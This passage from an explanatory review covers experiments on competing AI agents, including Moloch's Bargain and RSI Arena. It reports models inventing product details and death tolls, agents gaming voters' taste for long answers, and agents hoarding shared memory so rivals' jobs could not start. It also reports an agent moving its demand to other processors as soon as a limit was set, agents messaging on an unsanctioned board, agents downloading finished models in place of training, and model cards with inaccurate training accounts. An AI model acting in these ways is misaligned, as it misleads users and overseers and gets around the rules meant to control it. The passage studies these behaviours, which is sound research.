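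A small test with people supports the claim that the models became more persuasive. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The test does not show that false claims caused this preference.

It is also unclear whether the models deceived anyone deliberately. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. GPT-4o compared each message with its source, which can reveal a false claim but not whether the trained model knew it was false. The models never met a rival or read its messages, so the study is evidence about exaggeration under selection, not about how agents treat each other.

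### Training on real votes

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment. Ten agents, each based on a different leading AI model, spent six days from 29 September training their own versions of the same language model. Visitors to a website then asked questions and chose between anonymous answers from two of the trained models. In a second stage, each agent received 213 to 276 of these comparisons involving its own model and had three more days to improve it.

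The voters had a strong preference that the agents could exploit. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72 per cent of decisive votes. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training data to encourage longer answers. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508. Its rating had been 207 points below that of a reference model from NVIDIA, and the gap shrank to 35 points even after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. (On this scale, a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64 per cent of votes.)

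Longer answers are not necessarily exaggerated, and some of the earlier answers were too short to be useful. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap to the reference.

The safety results are mixed, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* might lead one to expect a steady decline. On a test of how much a model helps with harmful requests, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash got much worse, going from 2.6 to 24.5, but three others improved. On a test of honesty under pressure to lie, six of the ten models improved, and the MiniMax-trained model improved most, despite its worse result on the first test.

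These changes may have little to do with the votes, because the agents also had more time and computing in the second stage, and no agent received the extra time without the votes. The changes were also in the models that the agents trained, not in the agents' own conduct. Huang and colleagues found no sign in the second stage's recorded actions that agents tried to persuade voters, impersonate other models or tamper with the voting.

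### Rivals on one cluster

The agents in *RSI Arena* competed with very little contact. Each worked on its own virtual machine, and the rules barred it from using another participant's data, code or trained models. Such separation can fail. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

The *RSI Arena* agents affected each other mainly by sharing 64 graphics processors. Each agent could use up to 16 at a time, so they could not all have their full allowance at once. They had to queue, and one job by Kimi K3 waited almost 31 hours.

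When two late entrants joined, use of the cluster fell sharply even though other jobs were waiting. The cause was a shortage of ordinary computer memory, which agents had to reserve for each job but which did not count towards their budgets. On one machine, MiniMax M3.1 Flash was running four jobs on four processors, with 120 gigabytes of memory reserved for each job. The other four processors were idle because too little memory was left to start one of GLM-5.3's jobs.

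Eight of the ten agents had been making large reservations, with 427 such jobs in the previous 24 hours, so this looks more like a common habit than a plan against GLM-5.3. Huang and colleagues report no evidence of intent. A spectator might still have suspected sabotage, since one competitor was blocking another and losing nothing by it. Showing sabotage would take more specific evidence, such as a record of an agent working out which rival its reservation would delay, or reserving more when that rival had a job waiting.

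One minute after the organisers limited memory to 64 gigabytes per processor, Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs from one processor with 80 gigabytes to two processors with 120 gigabytes in total. This kept the jobs within the new limit but used an extra processor for each. Organisers who restrict one shared resource should expect demand to move to another.

The competition did not lead every agent to take shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra and MiMo-V2.6-Pro both found test questions in their training data and removed them without being asked. Each time, Astra also retrained its model from scratch. Cheating would have meant a score of zero, so a wish to avoid disqualification could explain this as well as a concern for honest results. Huang and colleagues checked for training on the test sets and found none.

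### False results in a shared record

An inaccurate report does more damage when other agents build on it. In Parameter Golf, agents copied rule-breaking methods before the organisers had judged them. Schmidgall and Moor found invented results in the work of their automated laboratories. These cases show that false results can enter a shared record and that invalid methods can spread between agents, but not how far a false result typically spreads.

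To measure this, researchers could place a false result in a record and count how many agents use it, how many test it and how long correction takes. They could repeat the experiment with and without a verifier, and with the result credited to a teammate or to a rival. None of the rivalry experiments described above did this. El and Zou's models had no shared record, and the agents in *RSI Arena* were not allowed to build on each other's work.

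A false result would spread less if agents checked it more often. Suppose agents read the result one after another, and each has a one-in-five chance of testing it before building on it. If the first test exposes the error to everyone, four agents on average will already have built on the result. With a one-in-two chance of testing, the average falls to one. This assumes that each agent decides independently whether to test. Copies of the same model may all tend to skip the same check, and the error could then spread much further.

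Some verifiers can stop a false result before anyone builds on it. In the K2 Team's simulated lab, a paper with a wrong answer should fail the conference's first check. But researchers can send private messages, sell files and post on the social network. The conference does not check any of these, so a rival could still waste days on a false tip.

*RSI Arena* required an agent submitting a model to name the completed job that had trained it, and the platform checked the record and the files. This makes it harder for agents to pass off somebody else's work as their own. Huang and colleagues point out that in PostTrainBench, an earlier test of agents that train models, some agents had downloaded finished models instead of training their own.

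But a sound model can come with an inaccurate description. The agents in *RSI Arena* also wrote *model cards*, which describe how they trained their models. Independent checks found errors in some of the cards, including wrong training counts and the wrong hardware. The errors could be honest mistakes. Huang and colleagues recommend checking agents' accounts against the execution records. In an open arena, a competitor might copy a training recipe from such a card because the model had scored well, even though the verifier had confirmed only the score and not tested the recipe.
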